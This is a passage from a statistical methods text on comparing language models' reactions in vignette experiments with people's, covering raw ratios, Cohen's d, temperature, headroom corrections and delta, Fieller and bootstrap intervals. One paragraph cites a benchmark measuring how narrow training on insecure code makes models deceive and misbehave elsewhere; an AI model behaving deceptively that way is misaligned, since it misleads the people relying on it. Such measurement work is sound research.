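Dividing both changes by the human standard deviation avoids this problem, but the standard deviation then cancels out and leaves the raw ratio. The human standard deviation is still useful for expressing a gap between the model and people. In the property story, GPT-4's change was 0.4 points smaller than the human one, or a quarter of a human standard deviation.

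Squared measures exaggerate further. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* compares models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of these people saw an AI-generated credibility label beside each headline. In raw points, people rated headlines that suited their own politics 0.50 higher than headlines that suited the other side. The gap was 0.86 times as large for GPT-5.2 and 0.36 times as large for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B showed no gap.

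For the effect of the label, the paper switches to partial η², the share of the variance that a factor accounts for after excluding the variance explained by the other factors in the analysis. It was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.168 for Llama. Llama's value is 56 times that of people, but partial η² grows roughly with the square of d, so Llama's effect is only about 8 times as large when both values are converted to d.

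Even the figure of 8 may be partly due to a small denominator. The models ran at temperature 0, so their ratings varied only with the contents of the prompt, and Llama's ratings did not depend on whether a headline's politics matched the reader's. If little else affected its ratings, the label would account for a large share of their variance even if it did not change them much. Partial η² also has no sign, so the direction of the effect needs a separate check.

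### The replication of 156 experiments

The best-known evidence that language models exaggerate human effects uses standardised measures. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 scenario experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The experiments, from five leading journals, supplied nearly 700 tests of main effects (whether one factor changes the answers) and over 160 tests of interactions.

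Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of main effects replicated, compared with 46% to 63% of interactions. Replication rates were much lower for studies about race, gender or ethics. The models' Fisher z values were about two to three times the human ones. Where the original study found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. All three models are now old, but the problem of interpretation would be the same with newer ones.

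Low spread in a model's answers could by itself produce an excess this large. Suppose the human d is 0.5 and a model's average rating moves by the same number of points as people's. If the model's answers have half the human standard deviation, its d is 1.0 and its Fisher z is 1.9 times the human one. With a third of the human standard deviation, its z is 2.8 times as large. Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-4 rated breaking the rule, its spread was 28% of the human spread in the property story and 75% in the triage story, so a half or a third is plausible. On the property rating, GPT-4's z would be 1.9 times the human value, close to the bottom of the range that Cui and colleagues report, even though its rating moved only about half as far as people's.

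The models' many significant results where the original studies found none could arise in the same way. With 100 answers per condition and a standard deviation of 1.5, a change of 0.2 points is about 0.9 standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant. Cui and colleagues observe that the models' confidence intervals were narrower and that the significant results might reflect cleaner data, though they warn that the models may be overestimating the effects. Some of the original studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

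Low spread probably explains only part of the excess. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, project leader Li Ning attributes the excess to both bigger differences between groups and smaller differences within them. Only the first would raise R. Mühlenbernd's ratios, which use unstandardised ratings, also show far larger changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in people.

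Li and Ji measured errors in percentage points, so a small standard deviation could not inflate them. Their main data set covers 11 interventions meant to change people's views or behaviour on climate, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Predictions from three small commercial language models differed from the measured effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for ordinary regression models. In the three interventions Li and Ji examined most closely, GPT-4o mini tended to overestimate the effects on attitudes. Its errors on behaviour were less consistent, and it underestimated at least one effect.

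Only the means and standard deviations of each experiment can show how much of the excess in the 156 experiments comes from larger changes and how much from smaller spreads. Until then, "two to three times" is not a value of R and should not be used to correct predicted ratings. In the property story, GPT-4's change was 0.5 points and the human change was 0.9, so halving GPT-4's change to 0.25 would make the prediction worse.

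### Temperature and the size of d

A model's spread also depends on settings the researcher chooses. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested how much temperature matters. They took 14 text-based studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with new participants. Nine of the 14 had replicated with people. The team collected 1,000 sets of answers per set-up from GPT-4o and three small open models, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, plus 1.5 for the open models.

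At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effect sizes were larger than 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.0, even in the original studies. The table shows Cohen's d for one of the experiments, in which participants judge whether a company executive intentionally caused a side effect of a decision. The side effect is either harmful or helpful, and people are more likely to call the harmful one intentional.

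| Model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.12 | 21.55 | 10.39 | not run |
| Mistral 7B | 6.36 | 4.38 | 3.04 | no usable result |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.23 | 1.80 | 1.70 | no usable result |
| Llama 3 8B | no value | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

A d of 21.55 gives very little information about how far the ratings moved. No change on a seven-point scale can exceed 6 points, so a d this large requires a standard deviation below 0.28. The ratings could have moved 6 points with a standard deviation of about 0.28, or 1 point with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

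For Mistral and Qwen, the effect shrinks as the temperature rises, as Saynova and colleagues expected. But GPT-4o still has a d above 10 at temperature 1.0, which most researchers would regard as neutral, and Llama's d was larger at 1.0 than at 0.5. Avoiding low temperatures therefore reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

Temperature sometimes changes the average answer as well as the variance, although Saynova and colleagues conclude from histograms of the answers that it changes only the variance. In their results for a study of whether people think that coming to class unprepared makes a teacher more likely to call on them, Llama's d was −4.42 at temperature 0.1, −0.21 at 0.5 and +0.17 at 1.0. A change in spread cannot reverse the sign of d, so the difference between the averages must have reversed. A small spread inflates d but not the raw ratio. The raw ratio still depends on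 the temperature, though, so papers need to report the temperature with either measure.

If a model gives the same answer every time, d is undefined. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 Many Labs 2 studies on a version of GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of them because the model answered nuanced questions almost identically from run to run, as if there were a correct answer. Saynova and colleagues counted such cases as failed replications. That choice penalises a model that always answers 6 in one condition and always 3 in the other, even though its answers separate the conditions perfectly.

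Researchers can increase the spread of a model's answers by having it play different people. In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier assigned models personas with varied demographic and psychological traits. In their pilot results on Many Labs 2, the average variance of the answers was 2.4 times as large with personas as without. If the averages stayed the same, this would cut every d by about a third, since the standard deviation grows by √2.4, or 1.55. Agreement with the human replications also rose, from 7.7% of studies to 37.5%, so the personas probably did more than add noise. Still, researchers cannot treat d as a fixed property of the model if rewriting the prompts can change it by a third.

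*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates supply chains in which small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. Sharing information reduced these swings in all four groups of model agents, whereas studies with people had found mixed results. The models' orders also varied much less than people's, which the paper describes as a possible "sensitivity advantage" because effects stand out more clearly. This low spread is a good reason to use models to find out which way an effect might go, but it does not help predict how clearly the effect will stand out among people, whose answers vary more.

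### The ends of the scale

GPT-4 gave following the property rule a rating of 7.0 in every run at both levels of stakes. The change and the standard deviation are therefore both 0, so d is 0/0, which is undefined. Wu and colleagues accordingly ran no significance test for this rating. Only the raw ratio is defined, and it equals 0.

The change of 0 does not prove that GPT-4 ignored the stakes. Its rating of 7 could have fallen by up to six points, but a 7 may cover a range of judgments, from "acceptable" to "so obviously acceptable that the question is odd", and the scale would not show a shift within that range.

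With the triage rule, only the low-stakes ratings were constant, at 7.0, while the high-stakes ratings averaged 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Dividing the difference by the combined standard deviation gives a d of −0.64. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the baseline condition alone, which is zero here and would make the effect infinite. Dividing by the high-stakes standard deviation gives −0.45.

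In other cases the limits of the scale prevent a model from matching people. Mixtral's average rating for breaking the triage rule was 6.5 at low stakes, so it could rise by at most 0.5 points, while people's average rose by 1.2. Even if Mixtral had answered 7 every time at high stakes, its ratio would have been only 0.42. Its average fell by 0.2, however, so the upper limit does not explain the result.

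One remedy is to divide each change by the room that was left. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, do this in a benchmark of how training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. They measure how often the model shows each of eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after the training, and calculate

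Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A corrected value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible rate. The correction matters because the starting rates differ widely. Deception already occurred in 46% to 70% of responses before training, so it had much less room to increase than behaviours that started near zero. An increase of 15 percentage points counts as 0.5 if the starting rate was 70%, but only 0.15 if it was zero. Domingues and colleagues also publish the uncorrected differences and advise caution with the deception figures.

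Changes in ratings can be standardised in the same way, by dividing each change by the distance from the low-stakes average to the end of the scale it moved towards. For breaking the triage rule, GPT-4's average rating rose by 1.4 of a possible 3.6 points, and people's rose by 1.2 of a possible 2.8. Standardising lowers the ratio of GPT-4's change to people's from 1.17 to 0.91, so a slight over-reaction becomes a slight under-reaction. For breaking the property rule, the ratio falls from 0.56 to 0.39, because GPT-4's average started lower than people's and had more room to rise.

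This correction assumes that changes covering the same share of the remaining room are equally large reactions, so going from 0% to 50% counts the same as going from 90% to 95%. The data don't guarantee this. The correction also treats a group's average as if it were one person's answer, although an average of 4.4 may include many people who already answered 7 and could go no higher.

The choice of baseline also matters. With the formula from Domingues and colleagues, an increase from 80% to 90% scores 0.5, while a decrease from 90% to 80% scores −1. Their comparison has a natural baseline, the model before training, but a vignette experiment that compares low and high stakes has none. A researcher who uses this correction in such an experiment therefore has to choose a baseline and justify it, which the raw ratio does not require.

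Log odds also give extra weight to changes near the ends of the scale, but they can shift the ratio in the opposite direction from the headroom correction. In the earlier example, the human share rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the model's probability from 0.05 to 0.10. The ratio of the model's change to the human change is 0.5 in probability, 1.8 in log odds and 0.26 as a share of the remaining room. Log odds magnify the model's change because it lies near zero, whereas the headroom correction shrinks it because nearly the whole scale was still available.

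Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, the rates that result when a model gives the same answer every time. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the count of each answer. If a model breaks a rule in 0 of 50 runs at low stakes and in 50 of 50 at high stakes, the corrected change in log odds is 9.2. With 500 runs at each level and the same pattern, it is 13.8. The measured effect grows because there are more runs, although the change in probability is 1 in both cases.

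### Which form suits which question

The raw ratio is the right measure of whether a model's ratings move as far as people's on the same scale. Reporting the standard deviations beside it lets readers calculate a standardised version, whereas they can't recover the raw changes from a paper that gives only d.

When the outcome is a choice, the difference in probability suits questions about consequences, such as how many more people would break a rule or how many more decisions a model would change. Log odds suit comparisons between groups that start from different rates, if there is reason to think the factor multiplies the odds by a similar amount in each group, but they work poorly when a model gives the same answer every time. The share of remaining room is easiest to defend for rates with a natural baseline and a meaningful worst case, as in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues.

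Experiments that measure different things, such as ratings and sums of money, are hard to compare without standardising the effects. If people and the model answered on the same scale within each experiment, dividing both changes by the human standard deviation makes the results comparable across experiments without inflating the model's effect when its answers vary little.

A model's own d is especially risky for planning studies with people, which is one use Cui and colleagues suggest for such simulations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, a study needs roughly 16/d² participants per condition. For breaking the property rule, GPT-4's d of 1.10 gives about 13 participants per condition, while the human d of 0.56 gives about 50. A researcher who relied on GPT-4's d and recruited 13 people per condition would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting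 the effect.

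## When the human change is small

In the property story that Wu and colleagues used, higher stakes lowered people's average rating of following the rule by 0.5 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.4. The ratio of changes, R, is 0.8, which would be a near match, but the human change has a standard error of 0.29, and the data are also compatible with ratios of 0, 10 and −10. Because R divides by the human change, it is unreliable when that change may be close to zero, however many times the researcher runs the model.

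### How the ratio becomes unstable

Suppose a factor truly moves both people and a model by 0.2 points, so the true ratio is 1. The researcher has run the model so many times that the estimate of its change has almost no error. The estimate of the human change has a standard error of 0.3, which is typical of an experiment with 50 people per condition. The table shows R for different estimates of the human change.

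| Estimated human change | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 20 | −20 | −2 |

Every estimate in the table lies within one standard error of the truth. About a quarter of such experiments would find a negative human change, which gives R the wrong sign. About one in ten would find a human change between −0.05 and 0.05, giving an R above 4 or below −4. Estimates of 0.01 and −0.01 are practically the same evidence about people, but the first makes the model look like it over-reacts extremely and the second makes it look like it moves strongly in the wrong direction.

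Repeating the experiment many times and averaging the ratios would not help. If the estimates of the human change follow a normal distribution, the estimates closest to zero leave R with no finite mean or variance. The normal curve is almost flat near zero, so an estimate is about a tenth as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. But the ratios in the lower band are ten times as large, so both bands contribute the same amount to the mean. So does each of the infinitely many bands closer to zero. The contributions add up to infinity on one side of zero and to minus infinity on the other, so the mean is undefined. The variance depends on the square of the ratio, so each band closer to zero contributes ten times as much as the one before.

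*Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists (Franz, 2007), describes the extreme case in which both true changes are zero. If the two estimates are independent and normal, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of many such ratios is no more informative than a single one. In practice, the problem shrinks as the human change gets larger relative to its standard error. If the true human change is five standard errors from zero, fewer than one experiment in a million will produce an estimate with the wrong sign. *Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) provides software for checking when an ordinary approximation is good enough, even though the ratio's mean does not exist in theory.

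Real ratings are whole numbers, so with 50 people per condition the human change can only take values 0.02 apart. It cannot be 0.0001, but it can be exactly 0, and then R is undefined. In the example above, that would happen in about one experiment in fifty.

### The delta method

A confidence interval for R has to reflect the errors in both changes. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the true ratio, which unlimited data would give, and let e_M and e_H be the errors in the estimated model and human changes. Subtracting ρ from R gives

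R − ρ = (e_M − ρ × e_H) / D_H.

The delta method, which Franz calls the Taylor method, treats the D_H in this formula as a fixed number. People and the model answer separately, so their errors are independent, and the variance of the numerator is V_M + ρ²V_H, where V_M and V_H are the squared standard errors of the two changes. Replacing the unknown ρ with R gives

standard error of R = √(V_M + R²V_H) / |D_H|.

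The 95% interval is R plus or minus t times this standard error, where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.98 for samples like those of Wu and colleagues.

Mixtral's rating of breaking the property rule rose by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.117, and people's rose by 0.9, with a standard error of 0.321. R is 1.78, and its standard error is √(0.0136 + 3.16 × 0.1028) / 0.9, or 0.65. The delta interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.1.

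Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the human data. Dividing the interval for the model's change, 1.37 to 1.83, by the human change of 0.9 gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.0, which is far too narrow because it treats the human change as exact. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and found several published studies that used it. In his simulations, it failed whenever the denominator had a larger relative uncertainty than the numerator. This is usually the case when language models are compared with people, because a model's answers vary little and extra runs are cheap.

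The delta method takes account of the human error but still relies on D_H being nearly fixed. If the model's change has no error, simple algebra gives the share of delta intervals that contain the true ratio:

| True human change, in standard errors | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% delta intervals that contain the true ratio | 93% | 91% | 89% | 82% | 68% | 34% |

When the true human change is two or more standard errors from zero, nearly all the misses occur because the human estimate is too large. An overestimate makes R too small and also makes the interval too narrow, because the formula divides by D_H.

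Franz recommends the delta method only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. The human changes in the triage story meet this condition, with standard errors of 21% and 27% of the change, but those in the property story do not, with standard errors of 36% and 58%.

### The Fieller interval

Multiplying both sides of the equation for R − ρ by D_H removes the division:

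D_M − ρ × D_H = e_M − ρ × e_H.

The right-hand side has a mean of zero and a variance of V_M + ρ²V_H, even when the human change is tiny. A researcher can therefore take any candidate value of ρ and test whether D_M − ρD_H differs significantly from zero. The Fieller interval consists of all the candidates that the test does not reject:

(D_M − ρD_H)² ≤ t²(V_M + ρ²V_H).

The delta method uses the same formula for the standard error but calculates it only once, at the estimate R. Fieller's method recalculates it for every candidate ratio, so large ratios get appropriately larger standard errors.

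The statistician E. C. Fieller developed this solution in papers from 1932 to 1954. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, restate the 1954 version and prove that it has exactly the stated coverage for pairs of normally distributed measurements. Ratings on a seven-point scale are not normally distributed, but the method mainly requires the averages to be close to normal. It worked well in von Luxburg and Franz's simulations with 20 observations from a strongly skewed distribution. It failed for distributions with very frequent extreme values, which cannot occur on a seven-point scale.

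Expanding the squares turns the condition into a quadratic inequality:

(D_H² − t²V_H)ρ² − 2D_M D_H ρ + (D_M² − t²V_M) ≤ 0.

If the human change is significantly different from zero, the first coefficient is positive and the solutions lie between two limits:

[D_M D_H ± √(D_M²D_H² − (D_H² − t²V_H)(D_M² − t²V_M))] / (D_H² − t²V_H).

If the first coefficient is negative, the curve opens downwards and the solutions run to infinity in both directions. The set can therefore take three shapes:

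| Shape | Condition |
|---|---|
| An ordinary interval with two ends | D_H²/V_H > t² |
| Every number except those in a gap | D_H²/V_H < t², but D_H²/V_H + D_M²/V_M > t² |
| Every number | D_H²/V_H + D_M²/V_M ≤ t² |

A drawing makes the shapes easier to understand, with the human change on the horizontal axis and the model's change on the vertical axis. The two estimates give a point, and R is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point has a width and height that match the confidence intervals of the two changes. Von Luxburg and Franz show that the Fieller set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse.

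If the ellipse lies wholly to one side of the vertical axis, the slopes of these lines have an upper and a lower limit. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, one of the lines is vertical. The slopes can then be arbitrarily large in either direction, and only a range between two finite values is excluded. If the origin lies inside the ellipse, every line through it crosses the ellipse, and the data do not exclude any ratio.

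The multiplier t depends on the sample sizes, the spreads and the candidate ratio. Krishnamoorthy, Lv and Chakraberty (2022), in *A new confidence interval for the ratio of two normal means*, give a formula for two independent groups, modelled on Welch's t-test. In their simulations, which used positive quantities well away from zero, the formula kept error rates close to the intended level even with groups of four and eight. In the examples below, t stays close to 1.98.

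Fieller's method sometimes gives an unbounded interval, and so must any method that keeps its stated coverage for a ratio of two normal means, as Koschat (1987) proved in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*. He also proved that, within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exact coverage. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, reached a similar conclusion about bounded intervals for a wider family of statistical problems. For those problems, according to Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, intervals that are always finite have a minimum coverage of zero, however large the fixed sample size.

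An interval for R that always has finite endpoints will miss the true ratio if the true human change is small enough. Human changes of 0.001 and 0.0001 produce practically identical data, but for the same model change their ratios differ tenfold. Resampling the data and recalculating R each time has the same limit, unless the resampling is built around Fieller's equation.

### Two ratios from the property story

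For Mixtral's rating of breaking the property rule, D_H² (0.81) is larger than t²V_H (0.40), so the Fieller interval is bounded. It runs from about 1.0 to 6.1, compared with 0.5 to 3.1 for the delta method. The Fieller interval extends much further above the estimated ratio of 1.78 than below it because a slightly smaller human change would raise the ratio a lot. The upper end is also sensitive to rounding. The unrounded human change could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0, and the upper end would be 9.7 at 0.8 and 4.4 at 1.0.

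Running Mixtral more times would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from 1.0 to 6.0 even if Mixtral's change had no error. The lower end is so close to 1 that whether the interval includes 1 depends on rounding. Mixtral's over-reaction is therefore less certain than it appears from the ratio of 1.78.

A reader who has only the two published 95% confidence intervals can still get a rough interval for the ratio. The intervals are 1.37 to 1.83 for Mixtral and 0.27 to 1.53 for people. Dividing the low end of Mixtral's interval by the high end of the human one, and the high end of Mixtral's by the low end of the human one, gives 0.9 to 6.9. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that combining two 95% intervals this way guarantees only 90% coverage for the ratio, although the result is usually wider than a 90% interval needs to be.

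The human change is even less certain for the rating of following the property rule, where it is −0.5, only 1.7 standard errors from zero. GPT-3.5's change is −0.4, with a standard error of 0.35 based on the roughly 30 usable answers per condition implied by the degrees of freedom that Wu and colleagues report. The delta interval for the ratio runs from −0.9 to 2.5, which is too wide to be useful. The Fieller set contains every number except those between about −4.0 and −1.0. Neither change is significant by itself, but the two together are just far enough from the origin for the set to exclude some ratios.

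Wu and colleagues nevertheless list this human effect as significant, with p = 0.04. Because they had predicted the direction, they used a one-sided test, which requires a change of only about 1.66 standard errors. Fieller's 95% interval has two ends only if the change is larger than about 1.98 standard errors. A 90% interval uses the same cut-off as the one-sided test, so it has two ends here, roughly −0.4 and 23. A one-sided test can therefore give good evidence that people react in the predicted direction even when the size of their reaction is too uncertain to divide by.

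The table gives both intervals for these two ratios and for five others from the same experiment.

| Model | Story and rating | Human change, in standard errors | R | Delta interval | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Triage, follow | 4.7 | 0.31 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | Triage, break | 3.8 | 1.17 | 0.4 to 1.9 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | Property, break | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
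| Mixtral | Triage, follow | 4.7 | −0.06 | −0.2 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
| Mixtral | Triage, break | 3.8 | −0.17 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.1 |
| Mixtral | Property, break | 2.8 | 1.78 | 0.5 to 3.1 | 1.0 to 6.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Property, follow | 1.7 | 0.80 | −0.9 to 2.5 | all except −4.0 to −1.0 |

The two methods nearly agree when the human change is far from zero or the model's change is close to zero. They differ most for Mixtral in the property story, where the ratio is large and the human change is uncertain. GPT-4's ratio in that story is 0.56, but the Fieller interval also includes a reaction almost twice as strong as people's, so GPT-4 may not have under-reacted. The firmest findings are that GPT-4 under-reacted in its ratings of following the triage rule and that Mixtral hardly reacted in the triage story.

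### Factors with no clear human effect

Some factors barely change people's judgments. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces OffTheRails, a benchmark of 50 moral dilemmas that GPT-4 generated by filling in templates. Each dilemma has eight versions, which combine three factors: whether the harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the main character acted or failed to prevent someone else from acting. In one dilemma, an architect named Noor renovates a park, so residents temporarily can't use it. In the omission version, Noor's colleague renovates the park and Noor does not intervene.

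Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how permissible the behaviour was and whether the character intended the harm. Each person rated 16 of the 80 items, which were based on ten dilemmas. The table shows the human changes with their 95% intervals. The last column shows a best case for R, which assumes that the model's change has no error and equals the human estimate. R is then 1, and all of its uncertainty comes from the human estimate.

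| Rating | Comparison | Human change | Best-case interval for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.6 to 3.0 |
| Permissible | Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Permissible | Action minus omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.5 to 4.0 |
| Intended | Means minus side effect | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Intended | Avoidable minus unavoidable | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | 0.8 to 1.3 |
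| Intended | Action minus omission | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) | all except −0.5 to 0.3 |

R would be informative for avoidability but much less informative for permissibility when harm is a means. Fränken and colleagues conclude that whether the harm came from action or omission had no credible effect on either rating. Their interval for permissibility excludes zero, but the effect is small and in the opposite direction from their prediction that people would judge harmful actions more severely than omissions.

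R has no useful meaning for intention. A model whose rating moved by 0.06 would get an R of 2, which looks like a strong over-reaction, and one whose rating moved by −0.03 would get −1, which looks like a reversal. Yet both changes lie inside the interval for people. GPT-4's permissibility ratings also showed no effect of action versus omission. If neither people nor a model react to a factor, they agree, but a ratio of roughly 0/0 does not measure that agreement.

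A small human change may also reflect the stories more than the people reading them. Earlier experiments had found that people reliably judge acting and failing to act differently. Fränken and colleagues suggest that their omission stories gave different results because the harm came from a second person whom the main character failed to stop. They also suspect that readers of the "avoidable" versions assumed someone else would have done the same anyway. Better stories might produce a larger human change, which would help more than any statistical correction.

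### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to drop every factor whose human effect is not significant. This guarantees Fieller intervals with two ends, but it biases the remaining ratios toward zero because the human effects that pass the test tend to be overestimated. Suppose the true human change is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.29. The estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 0.57, which happens in 41% of experiments. The significant estimates average 0.78. A model that also changes by exactly 0.5 then has an R of at most 0.88, and of 0.64 at the average estimate, so it appears to under-react even though it matches the true human change.

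The bias is much smaller for strong effects. With a true change of 1.2 and a standard error of 0.32, selection inflates the average estimate by only about 2%. Mühlenbernd calculated his ratios only for effects that were significant in people, so the ratios are probably too low. This bias cannot explain the strong over-reaction he found in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Selection also lowers the coverage of the confidence intervals. *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models* (Tsao, 1998) showed that if researchers use intervals that can be unbounded only when they are finite, the minimum coverage can fall to zero, and confirmed that this applies to Fieller's intervals. For example, if the true human change is half a standard error and the model's change has no error, about 8% of experiments produce a finite interval, and only 60% of those intervals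 contain the true ratio. If the true human change is a tenth of a standard error, only 13% of the finite intervals contain it. Fieller's method reaches 95% coverage overall because its unbounded sets count as successes, so the 95% no longer holds when a paper leaves them out.

Dropping weak factors also hides cases in which a model reacts to something that people ignore, and better statistics cannot fix this. For example, Llama 3.2 3B responded strongly to a credibility label that hardly affected people. A researcher who wants to drop factors can remove the selection bias by using a pilot study to choose which ones to drop and new participants to estimate the human changes. Publishing the human and model changes for the dropped factors keeps the model's over-reactions visible.

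A minimum denominator, such as 0.5 points, does not solve the problem if it ignores the standard error. The human change in GPT-3.5's unbounded example is 0.5, so it would pass. Requiring a change of at least three standard errors, in line with the limit Franz gives for the delta method, makes the ratios more stable but selects more strongly for overestimates of the human change. For a true change of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.32, the estimates that pass this stricter test average about 1.19, a third too high.

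Another version keeps all the factors but replaces any human change smaller than 0.5 with 0.5. This keeps R finite but changes its meaning. For these small effects, R is the model's change divided by the chosen minimum, so a researcher can raise or lower it by choosing another minimum. If people and a model both move by 0.1, R is 0.2 instead of 1, which makes an exact match look like a weak reaction by the model.

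A larger human sample attacks the cause. If the ratings have standard deviation s in both conditions, the human change will be k standard errors from zero when the number of people per condition is

n = 2k²s² / D_H².

The value of k depends on the goal. For an 80% chance that the Fieller interval has two ends, k is 2.8, which gives the earlier rule of about 16/d² people per condition. For a standard error of a third of the change, k is 3. For an interval of roughly ±0.25 around a ratio of 1, k is 7.8. The table applies the formula to the human data from Wu and colleagues, who had 50 people per condition, and assumes enough model runs to make the model's error negligible.

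| Story and rating | Human change | 80% chance of two ends | Standard error a third of the change | R within about ±0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, follow | −1.6 | 18 | 21 | 141 |
| Triage, break | +1.2 | 28 | 32 | 219 |
| Property, break | +0.9 | 50 | 58 | 391 |
| Property, follow | −0.5 | 133 | 152 | 1,036 |

Showing that people react therefore requires a much smaller sample than measuring a ratio precisely. The required sample is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the true change for following the property rule were −0.25 instead of −0.5, all the numbers in its row would quadruple. Published effects are often overestimates, so a sample size based on one may be too small.

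A study can need many fewer participants if each person rates both versions, provided it does not matter that they see what is changing. If each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, estimating the change in following the property rule with a standard error one third the size of that change takes 76 people in total instead of 304.

Pooling several stories that vary the same factor also reduces the error in the denominator. The researcher divides the model's average change by the average human change. Calculating a ratio for each story and averaging the ratios is much less reliable, because a single human change near zero can dominate the result. Franz found that intervals based on averaged ratios became less accurate when he increased the number of pairs from 20 to 500, because the average was biased.

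Pooling can hide differences between stories, as it does for Mixtral's ratings of breaking the rule. Averaged over the two stories, people's ratings rose by 1.05 points and Mixtral's by 0.7. The pooled ratio is 0.67, with a Fieller interval from 0.4 to 1.2, much narrower than the interval for the property story alone. But the separate ratios are −0.17 and 1.78, so 0.67 describes neither story. Pooling works best for different wordings of one story or for stories with similar ratios, and readers can only check whether it was suitable if the paper also reports the separate changes.

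Reporting the difference D_M − D_H avoids division. Its standard error is √(V_M + V_H), and it still works when people do not react. For GPT-3.5's rating of following the property rule, the difference is +0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +1.0. GPT-3.5's rating may have fallen by up to 0.8 points more than people's or by up to 1.0 points less, so the apparent match at R = 0.8 is mostly luck. In the omission example from OffTheRails, the model with an R of 2 would have a difference of 0.03, which accurately shows how close it is to people.

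The difference does not express the model's change as a proportion of the human change, which is the appeal of R. GPT-4's change in rating was 1.1 points smaller than the human change for the triage rule and 0.5 points smaller for the property rule. The difference therefore places GPT-4 closer to people in the property story, even though its rating of following the rule did not change at all there. Unlike R, the difference also depends on the units of the scale. If a paper reports D_M and D_H with their standard errors, readers can calculate the difference for every factor, and the ratio with its Fieller interval wherever the human change is large enough to support one.

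## Bootstrapping a ratio of changes

The delta and Fieller intervals need only the two changes and their standard errors, so a reader can calculate them from a published table. Researchers who have the individual answers can use the bootstrap instead. They treat these answers as the population, draw thousands of new samples from them and calculate R for each one. The spread of these ratios estimates how much R would vary if someone repeated the study. The method needs no formula for the standard error, which helps when a study has many stories, several wordings of each and unequal numbers of answers.

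For one story and two separate groups of people, the steps are:

1. Take the ratings from the low-stakes group and draw the same number of ratings from them at random, with replacement. Some ratings will appear more than once and others not at all. Do the same for the high-stakes group.
2. Subtract the new low-stakes average from the new high-stakes average. This gives the resampled human change.
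3. Repeat the first two steps with the model's answers to get the resampled model change.
4. Divide the resampled model change by the resampled human change.
5. Repeat all of this thousands of times, saving both changes and their ratio each time.
6. Sort the ratios. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

This version is called the percentile bootstrap. If each person rated both versions of the story, the researcher draws people instead of ratings and keeps each person's two ratings together.

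### A small example

Suppose again that four people rate an action 5, 6, 6 and 7 at low stakes, and four others rate it 3, 4, 4 and 5 at high stakes. A model answers 6, 6, 7 and 7 at low stakes and 5, 5, 6 and 6 at high stakes. The human change is −2, the model's change is −1, and R is 0.5. The table shows three possible draws.

| | People, low | People, high | Human change | Model, low | Model, high | Model's change | R |
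|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | −2.00 | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
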